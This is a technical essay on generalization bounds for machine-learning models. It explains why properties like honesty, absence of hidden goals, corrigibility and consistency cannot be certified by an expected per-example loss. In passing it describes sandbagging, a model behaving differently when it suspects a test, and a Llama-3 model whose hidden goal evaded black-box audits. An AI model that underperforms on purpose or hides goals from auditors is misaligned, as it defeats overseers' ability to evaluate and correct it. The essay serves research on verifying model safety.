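# Safety properties that cannot be written as an expected per-example loss

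## What a generalization bound certifies and what it requires

A generalization bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits, with a stated confidence, how far a machine-learning model's average loss on new examples can exceed its measured loss on a sample from the same source. Such bounds date from the early 1970s. For large neural networks they long gave useless limits, such as error rates above 100%, but since 2024 researchers have computed meaningful ones for language models with billions of parameters.

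A generalization bound can help certify a safety property only if the property can be written as an average of per-example losses. Several important properties do not fit that form: honesty relative to what the model itself believes, the absence of hidden goals, corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction and shutdown), and some limits on an agent's conduct over a whole run.

### From one example to an expected loss

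A model $h$ maps inputs to outputs, such as a prompt to a reply or an image to a label. An example $z$ is an input together with any label the tester needs for scoring, such as the correct answer. For an agent, an example may be a starting situation that leads to a run of many steps.

The per-example loss $\ell(h,z)$ is a number that the tester can compute from one sampled input and the model's recorded behaviour on it, with nothing else needed. In a pass/fail test it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The distribution $D$ is the source of the examples: it gives each possible example its probability of turning up. A sample is a set of $n$ examples from $D$. Two averages follow, the measured loss $\hat L$ and the expected loss $L$:

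$$\hat L(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h,z_i),\qquad L(h)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}[\ell(h,z)].$$

Nobody can compute the expected loss directly, because nobody holds the whole of $D$. A generalization bound, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define it, is a statement of the form

$$\Pr\big(L(h)\le \hat L(h)+\varepsilon(n,\delta)\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the draw of the sample. At $\delta=0.05$, a tester who repeated the procedure many times, with a new sample each time, would make a false statement at most one time in twenty.

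### A fixed model and a fresh sample

Suppose that the developer finishes the model before the tester draws the sample, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Write $X_i=L(h)-\ell(h,z_i)$, which has mean zero and a range of width 1. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$) gives, for any $\lambda>0$,

$$\Pr\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i X_i\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\Big[\prod_i e^{\lambda X_i}\Big]=e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\prod_i\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda X_i}\big]\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}.$$

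The equality in the middle needs independent examples. The last step is a lemma of Hoeffding's about variables of bounded range. Choosing $\lambda=4\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ yields Hoeffding's inequality: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

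If 100 of 10,000 tests fail, the square-root term in the bound is 0.0122 at 95% confidence. Adding it to the observed failure rate of 1% gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the true failure rate. This calculation does not depend on the model's size or training.

For pass/fail tests an exact calculation does better. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Available Guardrails* (2026) sets out for a fixed candidate, is the largest failure rate at which so few failures would still turn up with probability $\delta$. For 100 failures in 10,000 tests it is about 1.2%. With no failures at all the algebra takes one line. If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, and this equals 0.05 when $p=1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is very nearly $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 3,000 tests therefore give a true rate of at most about 0.1%. (Hoeffding's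 inequality would allow 2.2% on the same data, since it makes no use of the fact that a loss which is almost always zero varies very little.)

Such certificates are common. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) requires 299 runs without a failure to certify a 99% pass rate at 95% confidence, or 473 runs if one fails. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a system that turns plain descriptions into engineering models had no failures in 604 cases, which puts its failure rate below about 0.5%. This bound holds only for the mixture of prompts and language models in the test.

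### The price of choosing with the same data

The derivation fails if the sample was also used to pick the model. If 1,000 classifiers that guess at random are all tested on the same 100 yes/no questions, the luckiest will get about 66 right. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that classifier as if it had been chosen before the test gives a failure rate of at most 46% (34% plus 12 points), but its true failure rate is 50%.

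The repair is to make all 1,000 statements hold at once. The chance that at least one of $M$ statements is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, so each statement gets a share $\delta/M$ of the permitted error, and the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $M=1{,}000$, the $\ln M$ term, which accounts for the choice, widens the margin from 12 points to 22, and the 56% bound holds again.

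Ordinary training selects from an enormous set of models, which makes the bound's complexity term very large. One way to reduce this term is to limit how many models training can select from. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a language model through a series of two-way comparisons between candidate versions on the training data. After $b$ comparisons there are at most $2^b$ possible outcomes, so the complexity term is $b$ bits, however many parameters change. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with 7,473 for training, the bound allows 100 to 150 comparisons. Although this is very little training, 150 comparisons raised Qwen-2.5-3B-instruct's accuracy on the test problems from 80.0% to 82.9%.

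PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") share out the permitted error unequally. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a prior $P$, a probability for every possible model. A model $h$ then pays $\ln(1/P(h))$ in place of $\ln M$, so a model that the prior favoured is cheap. If training produces a distribution $Q$ over models, the price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, a measure of how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. A standard version is

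$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}L(h)\le\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a prompt that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash label comments as hate speech or not. Their prior was the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's text. Under this prior, the short prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a complexity penalty of 17.4 units, while a long, careful prompt with a list of protected characteristics has a penalty of 83.3. With 160 examples and 90% confidence, the short prompt's error is at most 47% and the long one's is at most 95%, although their error rates on test data are similar, at 11% and 14%.

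Compression bounds use a prior that gives a model with a $k$-bit description a probability of about $2^{-k}$. The complexity term in the bound is then $k\ln 2$. It depends on the length of the description rather than the number of parameters, so it can be small even for a network with a billion parameters. The guarantee covers the model that the short description reproduces, which is usually a cruder copy of the one in use.

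Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* that when a network has far more capacity than training data, no bound computed from the training set and the finished model alone can be tight for every learning algorithm and every distribution. In one version of their result, any such estimate is off by about an eighth or more for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. They point out that a fresh validation set always gives a bound, but consider it a measurement that does little to explain why a model generalizes. A certifier doesn't need that explanation. When the model is finished before it is tested on fresh examples, the bound needs no correction for model selection, and Hoeffding's inequality or the exact binomial calculation is enough.

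### What the bounds of 2025 and 2026 reach

In pretraining, a language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Whole documents are too few to make good examples for a bound, so *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts every token as a data point, using a theorem that allows for dependence between tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened this approach and applied it to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In its worked example, with three bits per parameter and twenty training tokens per parameter, the expected loss exceeds the measured loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The measured loss is about 2 nats,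 and uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11. The bound applies to a smoothed copy of the model with its parameters rounded to a few bits. The expected loss is an average over fresh next tokens in contexts from the training data, so the bound does not cover new documents.

Better compression gives tighter bounds. In *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues train a student model on text that it generates itself, while a stronger teacher picks which of the student's proposals to use. Describing the student requires encoding only the teacher's picks, which take few bits where the two models agree. The description comes to about one bit per parameter, and the resulting bounds for billion-parameter models are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even if rounding is assumed to do no damage. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts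 active features in a sparse dictionary instead of parameters, but its bounds are closer to the loss from guessing than to the measured loss.

Next-token loss is only distantly related to the behaviour a safety case describes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is closer, because a program checks each answer and the loss is task failure. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bounded the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Because replies are sampled randomly, they rewrote each reply as a fixed function of the prompt and some random noise, and treated the noise as part of the example. They first trained a strong teacher, then used it to train a student that differs from the base model only by a tiny, heavily rounded update. The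 bound applies to the student, which keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) bounds the error of unmodified networks by dividing the input space into regions and combining the training error with a term for how the data spread over them. It covers 30 image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Bazinet and colleagues recomputed this bound on two smaller image sets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and got error bounds of 87% and 91%, while guessing errs 90% of the time. Their own method certifies a simpler surrogate model, then measures how often the surrogate and the target disagree on unlabelled data. It works well for image classifiers but poorly for GPT2, a small language model. They could bound GPT2's loss on product reviews only by 0.152, when the largest possible value was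 0.18. Bounds obtained by formally verifying the network, as in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), loosen as networks get deeper.

| Source | Loss or score | Version of the model | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues | nats per token | smoothed, rounded copy | about 3.8 | about 2 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | bits per token | Gemma-2B, through sparse features | 13.6 (guessing: 18.0) | 6.4 |
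| Zhu and colleagues | task accuracy | rounded student of Qwen3.5-4B | 6–11% below the measured accuracy | varies by task |
| Than and Phan | classification error, ImageNet | unmodified | 30–46% with the best regions | 12–30% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | classification error, CIFAR10 | unmodified ResNet18 | 17.4% at best | 5.8% |

It is hard to get a tighter bound than plain testing gives. The 17.4% in the last row comes from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so it is essentially a test-set bound. On ImageNet, too, one large classifier has a test error of 20.3% and a bound of 30.0%, but if its 50,000 validation images count as a fresh sample, Hoeffding's inequality alone puts its error below 21%.

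### What every bound takes for granted

All these results start from a loss that can be computed on each example. Zhu and colleagues compute it with a mathematics library or a set of unit tests, while for ImageNet it comes from comparing the model's output with a label. The loss can also come from another model's verdict, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives bounds for such judges. Learning theory also covers losses on pairs of runs, but in every case some rule has to turn the record into a number.

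The examples must also come from the distribution that matters. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, includes the distribution in the specification. A claim that replies to prompts from a given harm-eliciting distribution are safe with probability at least 0.99, for example, covers only prompts from that distribution.

Independence is easy to lose in practice. A tester who writes 100 prompts and paraphrases each one 100 times does not have 10,000 independent tests, and may have little more than 100. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies, draws a new starting state and new noise for every episode to keep the episodes independent. The token-level bounds require a weaker condition than independence, but their guarantees are conditional on the contexts in the data.

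Finally, the average loss has to be the quantity of interest. A failure rate of 0.1% over ten million conversations means ten thousand failures, and the bound is the same whether those are spelling mistakes or instructions for making a poison. A tester can assign a larger loss to worse failures, but the margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the range of the loss. A loss that ranges from 0 to 1,000 therefore requires a million times as many tests as one that ranges from 0 to 1 to get the same margin.

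### No loss, rare failure and changed distribution

People often say that testing "cannot establish" a safety property, and they may be referring to any of three problems with largely different remedies.

Sometimes failures are too rare to sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a setting in which sampling produced no harmful output, so the exact lower bound on the probability of harm was zero and therefore uninformative. Certifying a failure rate below one in a million by plain sampling takes about three million runs without a failure. The difficulty here is the number of samples needed. Each harmful reply would be recognizable if it came up, so a per-example loss can be defined, and more samples or a cleverer search for failures would help.

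A certificate can fail when deployment differs from the test. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) sets confidence thresholds on ARC, a collection of school science questions, so that a model's accepted answers should be wrong at most 20% of the time. With the same threshold on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Llama3.1-8B was wrong about 50% of the time. The loss is still defined here, since anyone can score the TruthfulQA answers. Labelled examples from the new source restore the certificate, and Zhu and colleagues note that if those examples had no part in choosing the model, the only correction needed is a Hoeffding term.

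Some safety properties have no per-example loss. Suppose a model states that a bridge is safe. The tester can record the statement and have engineers inspect the bridge to find out whether the statement is true. But whether it was honest depends on what the model believed, which the record does not contain.

An unlimited record of the system's real deployment would help tell the cases apart. It would contain enough rare failures to count, and there would be no gap between test and deployment. But the statement about the bridge would still have no honesty score, and neither would any of the million statements after it, so a theorem would have no measured loss to work from. A developer who mistakes this for a problem of rare failure will run more tests, and one who mistakes it for a changed distribution will run more realistic ones, but the new records will still lack honesty scores.

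## How to test whether a property has a per-example loss

The missing belief in the bridge example is easy to notice, but other gaps in a record are harder to spot. Anyone can see whether two answers to the same question agree, but no loss on single runs captures this consistency, because the answers come from different runs.

Deciding such cases takes an exact question. Let a record $r$ be everything the tester holds after one run: the sampled input, any label that came with it, and the model's behaviour. A property has a per-example loss if there is a function $\ell$ that turns each record into a number, and a threshold $c$, such that for every model $h$ under consideration

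$$h\text{ has the property}\iff\mathbb E[\ell(r)]\le c.$$

The average is taken over the inputs from $D$ and the model's randomness. Once a tester has such a per-example loss, the generalization bounds apply directly, and the model passes if its measured loss plus the margin is at most $c$. If $c=0$, as for "never reveals the password", the model can't pass because the margin is positive for any finite sample, so the tester certifies a small failure rate instead.

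Whether a property has a per-example loss depends on what goes into the record, on the distribution, and on which models are under consideration. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state and is much like a loss with the sign reversed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

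### The constant loss

One objection is that every property has a per-example loss, because we can set the loss on every example to 0 if the model has the property and 1 if it lacks it. The average loss is then 0 for a model with the property and 1 for a model without it, so a threshold of 1/2 separates them. Hoeffding's inequality holds, and a single example would be enough to tell the models apart.

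A tester cannot compute this loss, even for the first example, without already knowing whether the model is honest. The definition above excludes it by requiring $\ell$ to depend only on the record, so that two models with the same record get the same value. Without this restriction, every property would have a per-example loss.

A similar trick appears in elicitation theory, the study of which statistics a forecaster can be led to report by minimizing an expected loss. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, point out that one real number can encode an entire probability distribution over the real numbers. A forecaster could report that number, and anyone could then decode the mean, the variance or any other statistic from it. Without restrictions on the losses, the reports or the decoding, every statistic would count as obtainable from a one-number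 report.

Because a per-example loss can depend only on the record, a quick way to rule one out is to find two models that produce the same records with the same probabilities, although only one has the property. For example, two models might both call the bridge safe, though one believes it and the other doubts it. If their records match in this way, every function of the record has the same expected value for both models, so testing more functions or comparing more runs can't distinguish them.

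Abel and colleagues give a similar small example. Two policies (rules for choosing actions) differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward function can rank one above the other.

### The mixing test

Many properties survive the check for identical records and still have no loss. To find them, take two models $h_0$ and $h_1$ that both have the property. Build a third model $m$ that flips a fair coin at the start of every run and then behaves like $h_0$ or $h_1$ for that run. Half of its records come from each, and averages are linear, so

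$$L(m)=\tfrac12L(h_0)+\tfrac12L(h_1).$$

If both losses on the right are at most $c$, then so is $L(m)$, and the coin-flipper must pass. So if both models have the property but the coin-flipper lacks it, no suitable $\ell$ and $c$ exist. Likewise, if both models fail, their losses are both above $c$, so the coin-flipper must fail too.

A tester may also use several losses and require the model's average on each one to stay under its own threshold. Mixing two passing models still gives a passing one, because each average stays under its threshold. But two failing models can now mix into a passing one, since they may have failed on different losses. Using several losses may therefore work when two bad models mix into a good one, which rules out a single loss, but no set of losses works when two good models mix into a bad one.

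The test and the two worked examples below are derived here from the linearity of averages, not taken from a published theorem. The closest published result, in Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), is about rewards. It starts with a finite list of policies, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable, and describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. One reward with a threshold can separate the two groups exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same frequencies as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Several rewards, each with its own threshold, can separate them exactly when no unacceptable policy has the same frequencies as a mixture of acceptable ones.

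If the list of models is finite, a computer can search for the loss. The unknowns are the values of $\ell$ on the possible records, and each listed model contributes one linear inequality. Abel and colleagues solve the reward version by linear programming. Their algorithm either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting it found some sets that no reward captures, so the failures aren't confined to contrived cases. Fewer sets had a reward when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

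### Consistency

Suppose a tester asks a model the same yes/no question in many separate runs and records each answer as 0 or 1. The model is consistent if it always gives the same answer. A model that always answers 0 is consistent, and so is one that always answers 1. An equal mixture of these two models answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which is as inconsistent as a model can be.

No single-run loss captures consistency, and neither does any set of them, because a mixture of two consistent models can be inconsistent. If a model passes when its average loss is at most $c$, then passing the first model requires $\ell(0)\le c$ and passing the second requires $\ell(1)\le c$. The coin-flipper's average loss, $\tfrac12\ell(0)+\tfrac12\ell(1)$, is then also at most $c$, so it passes despite being inconsistent.

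Comparing two independent runs measures whether the model answers consistently. If it answers 1 with probability $p$, the runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1/2 for one that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bounds still hold if each pair of runs counts as one example. If 6,000 runs make 3,000 pairs and every pair agrees, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the disagreement rate at 95% confidence. The model then gives its rarer answer at most about once in 2,000 runs.

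(For one fixed question there is another way out. The tester can measure how often the answer is 1 and accept the model if the figure is close to 0 *or* close to 1. That is a choice between thresholds, where a set of losses requires all of them to hold. It doesn't help when every run has a new question, because then no question has a measurable frequency of its own.)

One might reply that a developer can switch off random sampling, so that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The question then becomes whether it gives the same answer to two paraphrases, $x_1$ and $x_2$. There are four possible models, which answer 00, 11, 01 and 10. If the two prompts are equally likely, then

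$$L(00)+L(11)=L(01)+L(10),$$

because each side contains the same four terms. If the consistent models on the left both score at most $c$, at least one of the inconsistent ones on the right does too. A single loss still fails. Abel and colleagues give the mirror image of this argument, in which an agent must choose a different action in each of two states, and any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

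But for models without randomness, several losses can work. One score is +1 if the model answers 1 to $x_1$, −1 if it answers 1 to $x_2$, and 0 otherwise. Both consistent models average 0, while the inconsistent ones average +1/2 and −1/2, so an upper and a lower limit at 0 accept only the consistent models. Miura solves the different-actions task in the same way. An agent gets one point, discounted by 10% per step, each time it takes the second action. The total is 0 if it never does so, 10 if it always does, and in between for the two acceptable policies, so limits of 2 and 8 separate them. Miura also proved that such limits exist for every finite list of policies without randomness, as long as no acceptable policy has the same action frequencies as an unacceptable one. This approach fails when the model samples its answers, because a model that flips a coin for each paraphrase averages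 0 and passes.

### A secret bit

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, under a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A probabilistic version behaves differently from consistency in the mixing test.

Let the secret $s$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. One model outputs $s$ and another outputs $1-s$. Both leak the secret completely, since anyone who knows which model is running can work out $s$ from the output. A mixture that picks between them with a fair coin flip outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secret is, so it leaks nothing as long as the coin flip stays hidden. Mixing two models that leak can therefore produce one that doesn't, so no single per-example loss can express this property.

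Two losses do, if the tester records the secret. The first is 1 when the output equals $s$, and the second is 1 when it doesn't. The two averages add up to 1, so requiring both to be at most 1/2 forces both to equal 1/2. Write $q_1$ and $q_0$ for the probability of output 1 when the secret is 1 and 0. The output then matches the secret with probability

$$\tfrac12q_1+\tfrac12(1-q_0),$$

which is 1/2 exactly when $q_1=q_0$, that is, when the output is independent of the secret.

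With a sample, the tester can certify this only up to a margin. If 5,000 of 10,000 outputs match the secret, the tester can split the 5% error probability equally between the two losses and use Hoeffding's inequality to show, with 95% confidence, that neither average exceeds 51.4%. The threshold is also correct only if the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the secret were 1 nine times in ten, a model that always outputs 1 would match it 90% of the time and still leak nothing, so the tester would have to reweight the losses.

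If the tester doesn't record the secret, the two leaking models and their harmless mixture all produce the same record, a stream of fair coin flips. The check for identical records then rules out any loss.

Calibration behaves like the secret bit example. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Suppose two models always state 70% confidence, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. Both are miscalibrated, yet an equal mixture of the two is right 70% of the time and therefore calibrated, so a single per-example loss cannot capture calibration. If the model can state only ten levels of confidence, twenty losses are enough, with two at each level to set upper and lower limits on the average error.

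When confidence can be any number between 0 and 1, this would take infinitely many losses. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between the stated confidence and the true hit rate at that confidence. As Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, explain, nobody knows that hit rate, and the common way to estimate it, by grouping similar predictions, is often biased even with unlimited data. Their alternative is an average over pairs of examples. For a yes/no outcome $Y$ with predicted probability $g$, its square is

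$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-g)\,(Y'-g')\,k(g,g')\big],$$

where the primes mark a second, independent example and $k$ is a kernel, a function that gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions. If the model is overconfident around 70%, the two errors tend to have the same sign and their products average above zero. If it's calibrated, they cancel. For a suitable $k$ the whole expression is zero only when the model is calibrated, and the average over a sample of pairs estimates it without bias.

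### How elicitation theory puts the question

In elicitation theory, a loss scores a reported value against an outcome. Frongillo and Kash say that a loss elicits a statistic if, for every distribution, reporting the statistic's true value gives a lower expected loss than any other report. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median.

If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable statistic, reporting that value minimizes the expected loss under both. It therefore also minimizes the expected loss under any mixture of them, so the mixture must have that value too. Statisticians say the statistic has convex level sets.

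The variance is the standard example of a statistic without this feature. An outcome that is always 0 has variance 0, and so does one that is always 1, but their equal mixture has variance 1/4. These are the same models as in the consistency example. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) works out the general case. Mixing distributions with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$ in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ gives the variance

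$$\lambda\sigma_1^2+(1-\lambda)\sigma_2^2+\lambda(1-\lambda)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2.$$

If the two variances are equal, the last term pushes the mixture above them whenever the means differ.

You can still estimate a variance, but *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (Werner, 2024) notes that there is no objective way to compare rival estimates of it on test data. There are two ways around this. Frongillo and Kash ask for the mean and the mean of the squares, and compute the variance from them. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) uses two observations at a time, because $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$ averages to the variance.

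Casalaina-Martin and colleagues also analyze the chance that two draws agree, which is what the consistency test measures. If the loss uses one observation, a forecaster must in effect report the whole distribution, which takes 999 numbers when there are 1,000 possible answers, but if it uses two, one number is enough. Two observations aren't enough for every property. For example, the fourth central moment (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean) has no direct loss even on pairs.

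Certifying a property is slightly different from eliciting it, because a certifier needs to know only whether the value is acceptable, not what it is. For example, the square of the mean isn't elicitable, but it is at most 1 exactly when the mean lies between −1 and 1, and two per-example losses can express that condition. The two tasks are the same when the report itself is "pass" or "fail". "Pass" is then the better report exactly when the loss for "pass" minus the loss for "fail" averages at most zero, so the difference is a per-example loss with threshold 0. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show how much a second observation adds to such multiple-choice questions. For example, no loss on one observation can determine whether a distribution has high or low variance, but a loss on two observations can.

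A property can pass the mixing test without having a per-example loss. Similarly, in elicitation theory, the mode (the most common value) has convex level sets but isn't elicitable. The surest way to prove that a loss exists is to write it down.

### What can be missing

When a property has no per-example loss, the record lacks a second run, a label, the inputs that matter, or the right unit of observation. Each gap requires a different fix.

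Consistency lacks a second run. So does a limit on the average harm in the worst 5% of runs, because whether a run belongs to the worst 5% depends on the others. Suppose the limit is 1. A model that scores 1 on every run just meets it. So does a model that scores 0 except for one run in 400, where it scores 20. The worst 5% of their mixture average nearly 1.5, so mixing rules out any set of losses. Finance knows this measure as expected shortfall, and Frongillo and Kash list it among the risk measures that are not elicitable but need only a few reports. A certifier can settle for a cautious version. Fix a cutoff $t$ in advance and use the loss

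$$t+\frac{\max(y-t,0)}{0.05},$$

where $y$ is the harm score of a run. Its average is never below the true figure for the worst 5%, so a low average is enough to certify the limit. The price is that dividing by 0.05 can stretch the range of the loss up to twentyfold, and the margin with it.

Clarkson and Schneider's hyperproperties are properties of a whole set of runs, but some of them still have a per-example loss. One of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. They count this as a hyperproperty because whether one delay is acceptable depends on the others. But if each run has one request, the run's response time is a per-example loss, and the property limits the mean of that loss to one second.

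Testing a reply for honesty requires a label for what the model believes, which the inputs and replies don't include. Running the same model again doesn't supply that label. The check for identical records reveals the problem. If an honest and a dishonest model would give the same replies to every possible input, the missing information must be a label, and the tester has to look for it outside the inputs and replies.

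If the two models would behave differently on some input outside $D$, the tester lacks the inputs that would distinguish them. A hidden goal may show only when the model sees no sign of a test, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Llama-3 model of this kind that standard black-box audits could not tell from an aligned one. Tests of corrigibility have a related gap, because ordinary runs contain no attempt to correct the system. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". They proved that an ordinary reward can express such an instruction in any one fully known environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments, except in trivial cases. Whether a shutdown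 command would have worked is similarly a question about what could have happened, and the direct way to get a loss is to issue the command in some of the runs.

Whether a spending limit has a per-example loss depends on what counts as an example. Suppose an agent may spend at most $100 per run. One agent makes five $20 purchases in each run, and another makes six. If each example is a single purchase, no loss can distinguish the two agents, because every example is a $20 purchase even though only the second agent breaks the limit. Treating the whole run as one example solves this, since the loss can then be 1 when the total exceeds $100 and 0 otherwise.

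The instruction "always move in the same direction", an example from Abel and colleagues and from Skalse and Abate, fails the mixing test in the same way. An agent that always goes left obeys the instruction, and so does one that always goes up. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal, so if a reward for single moves makes both of these agents optimal, an agent that keeps switching between left and up is optimal too. Recording the whole path solves this, as does including the agent's first move in the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise reports that redefining the state resolves a counterexample from Abel and colleagues.

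| Property | Loss on one example? | What is missing | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of replies | yes, by a fixed rater or classifier | nothing | – |
| Rare catastrophe | yes | nothing, but failures are hard to sample | more runs or a search for failures |
| Mean response time | yes, the time itself | nothing | – |
| Calibration | one loss fails; several work for a few confidence levels | a second example | pairs with similar predictions |
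| Consistency | no | a second run | the same question asked twice |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of runs | no, only a cautious version | the other runs | a cutoff fixed in advance |
| Noninterference (output independent of a secret) | one loss fails; two work for a recorded fair bit | a label, or a second run | the secret, or a rerun with a different secret |
| Honesty | no | a label, the model's belief | evidence of the belief |
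| Absence of hidden goals | no | the inputs that matter | inputs that would reveal the goal, or evidence from the model's internals |
| Corrigibility | not on ordinary runs | the inputs that matter | attempts at correction during the test |
| Spending limit per run | not on single purchases | the right unit | the whole run as one example |

A property such as noninterference can have more than one repair. A tester who can set the secret but cannot record it may run the system twice, changing only the secret, and compare the outputs. If the output is random, two outputs can differ by chance, so the tester has to compare how often each output occurs under each value of the secret. When the secret is long and the output is free-form text, there are far too many combinations to count this way.

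## Properties that only a comparison of runs can show

Suppose many customers share one AI service, and one asks it for the delivery address on her account. It replies with a well-formed address, but nothing in the exchange shows whether the address is hers or another customer's. Running the same request again with the other customers' data changed would help. If the address changes too, their data affected her answer.

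Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, raises the same difficulty. One wrong answer could be an ordinary mistake, but if a model usually solves a set of problems and fails them when the prompt mentions that high scorers will face restrictions, the difference is evidence of sandbagging. Likewise, to find out whether a model behaves the same way when it is observed and when it isn't, a tester has to compare runs that differ only in signs that the model is being observed.

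### Traces and sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider represent a system as the set of traces it can produce, where a trace is the full record of one run. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in that set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. So is access control, which requires every operation to stay within the rights of whoever requested it. A tester can look for violations of either property by checking traces one at a time.

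A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is represented by the set of traces it can produce. Noninterference requires that one party's secret data not affect what another party sees. It is a hyperproperty because whether a trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce.

A few traces are enough to expose a violation of some hyperproperties. For a finite set $M$ of finite traces, $M\le T$ means that every trace in $M$ is the beginning of some trace in $T$. A hyperproperty $\mathbf H$ is $k$-safety if every system $T$ that violates it has a set $M\le T$ of at most $k$ traces such that no system $T'$ with $M\le T'$ satisfies $\mathbf H$. These partial runs prove the violation, whatever happens later or in other runs.

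*Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) gives a form of noninterference as an example of 2-safety. As long as two runs have had the same visible inputs, their visible outputs must match. If the inputs are identical and the outputs agree for two steps but differ at the third, the two runs together prove a violation.

Other violations take more runs to show. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into $k$ shares and must never output all of them, even across different runs. Showing a violation may take $k$ runs, and if the number of shares has no limit, no fixed $k$ is enough. The limit on mean response time isn't $k$-safety either, since enough fast runs can outweigh any finite number of slow ones. A large sample can still show with 95% confidence that the average is too high, because the limit can be written as an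 expected per-example loss.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that any $k$-safety hyperproperty of a system becomes an ordinary safety property of a combined system that runs $k$ copies side by side and treats their $k$ traces as one. With two copies, noninterference requires the outputs to match as long as the visible inputs match, and a tester can check this on each combined trace separately.

A system that satisfies a $k$-safety property still satisfies it after any change that only removes possible runs, but such a change can break some forms of noninterference. For example, a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit has the same set of possible outputs whatever the secret is. If an update leaves only the option of outputting the secret bit, the set of possible outputs depends on the secret.

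### What a monitor can learn from one run

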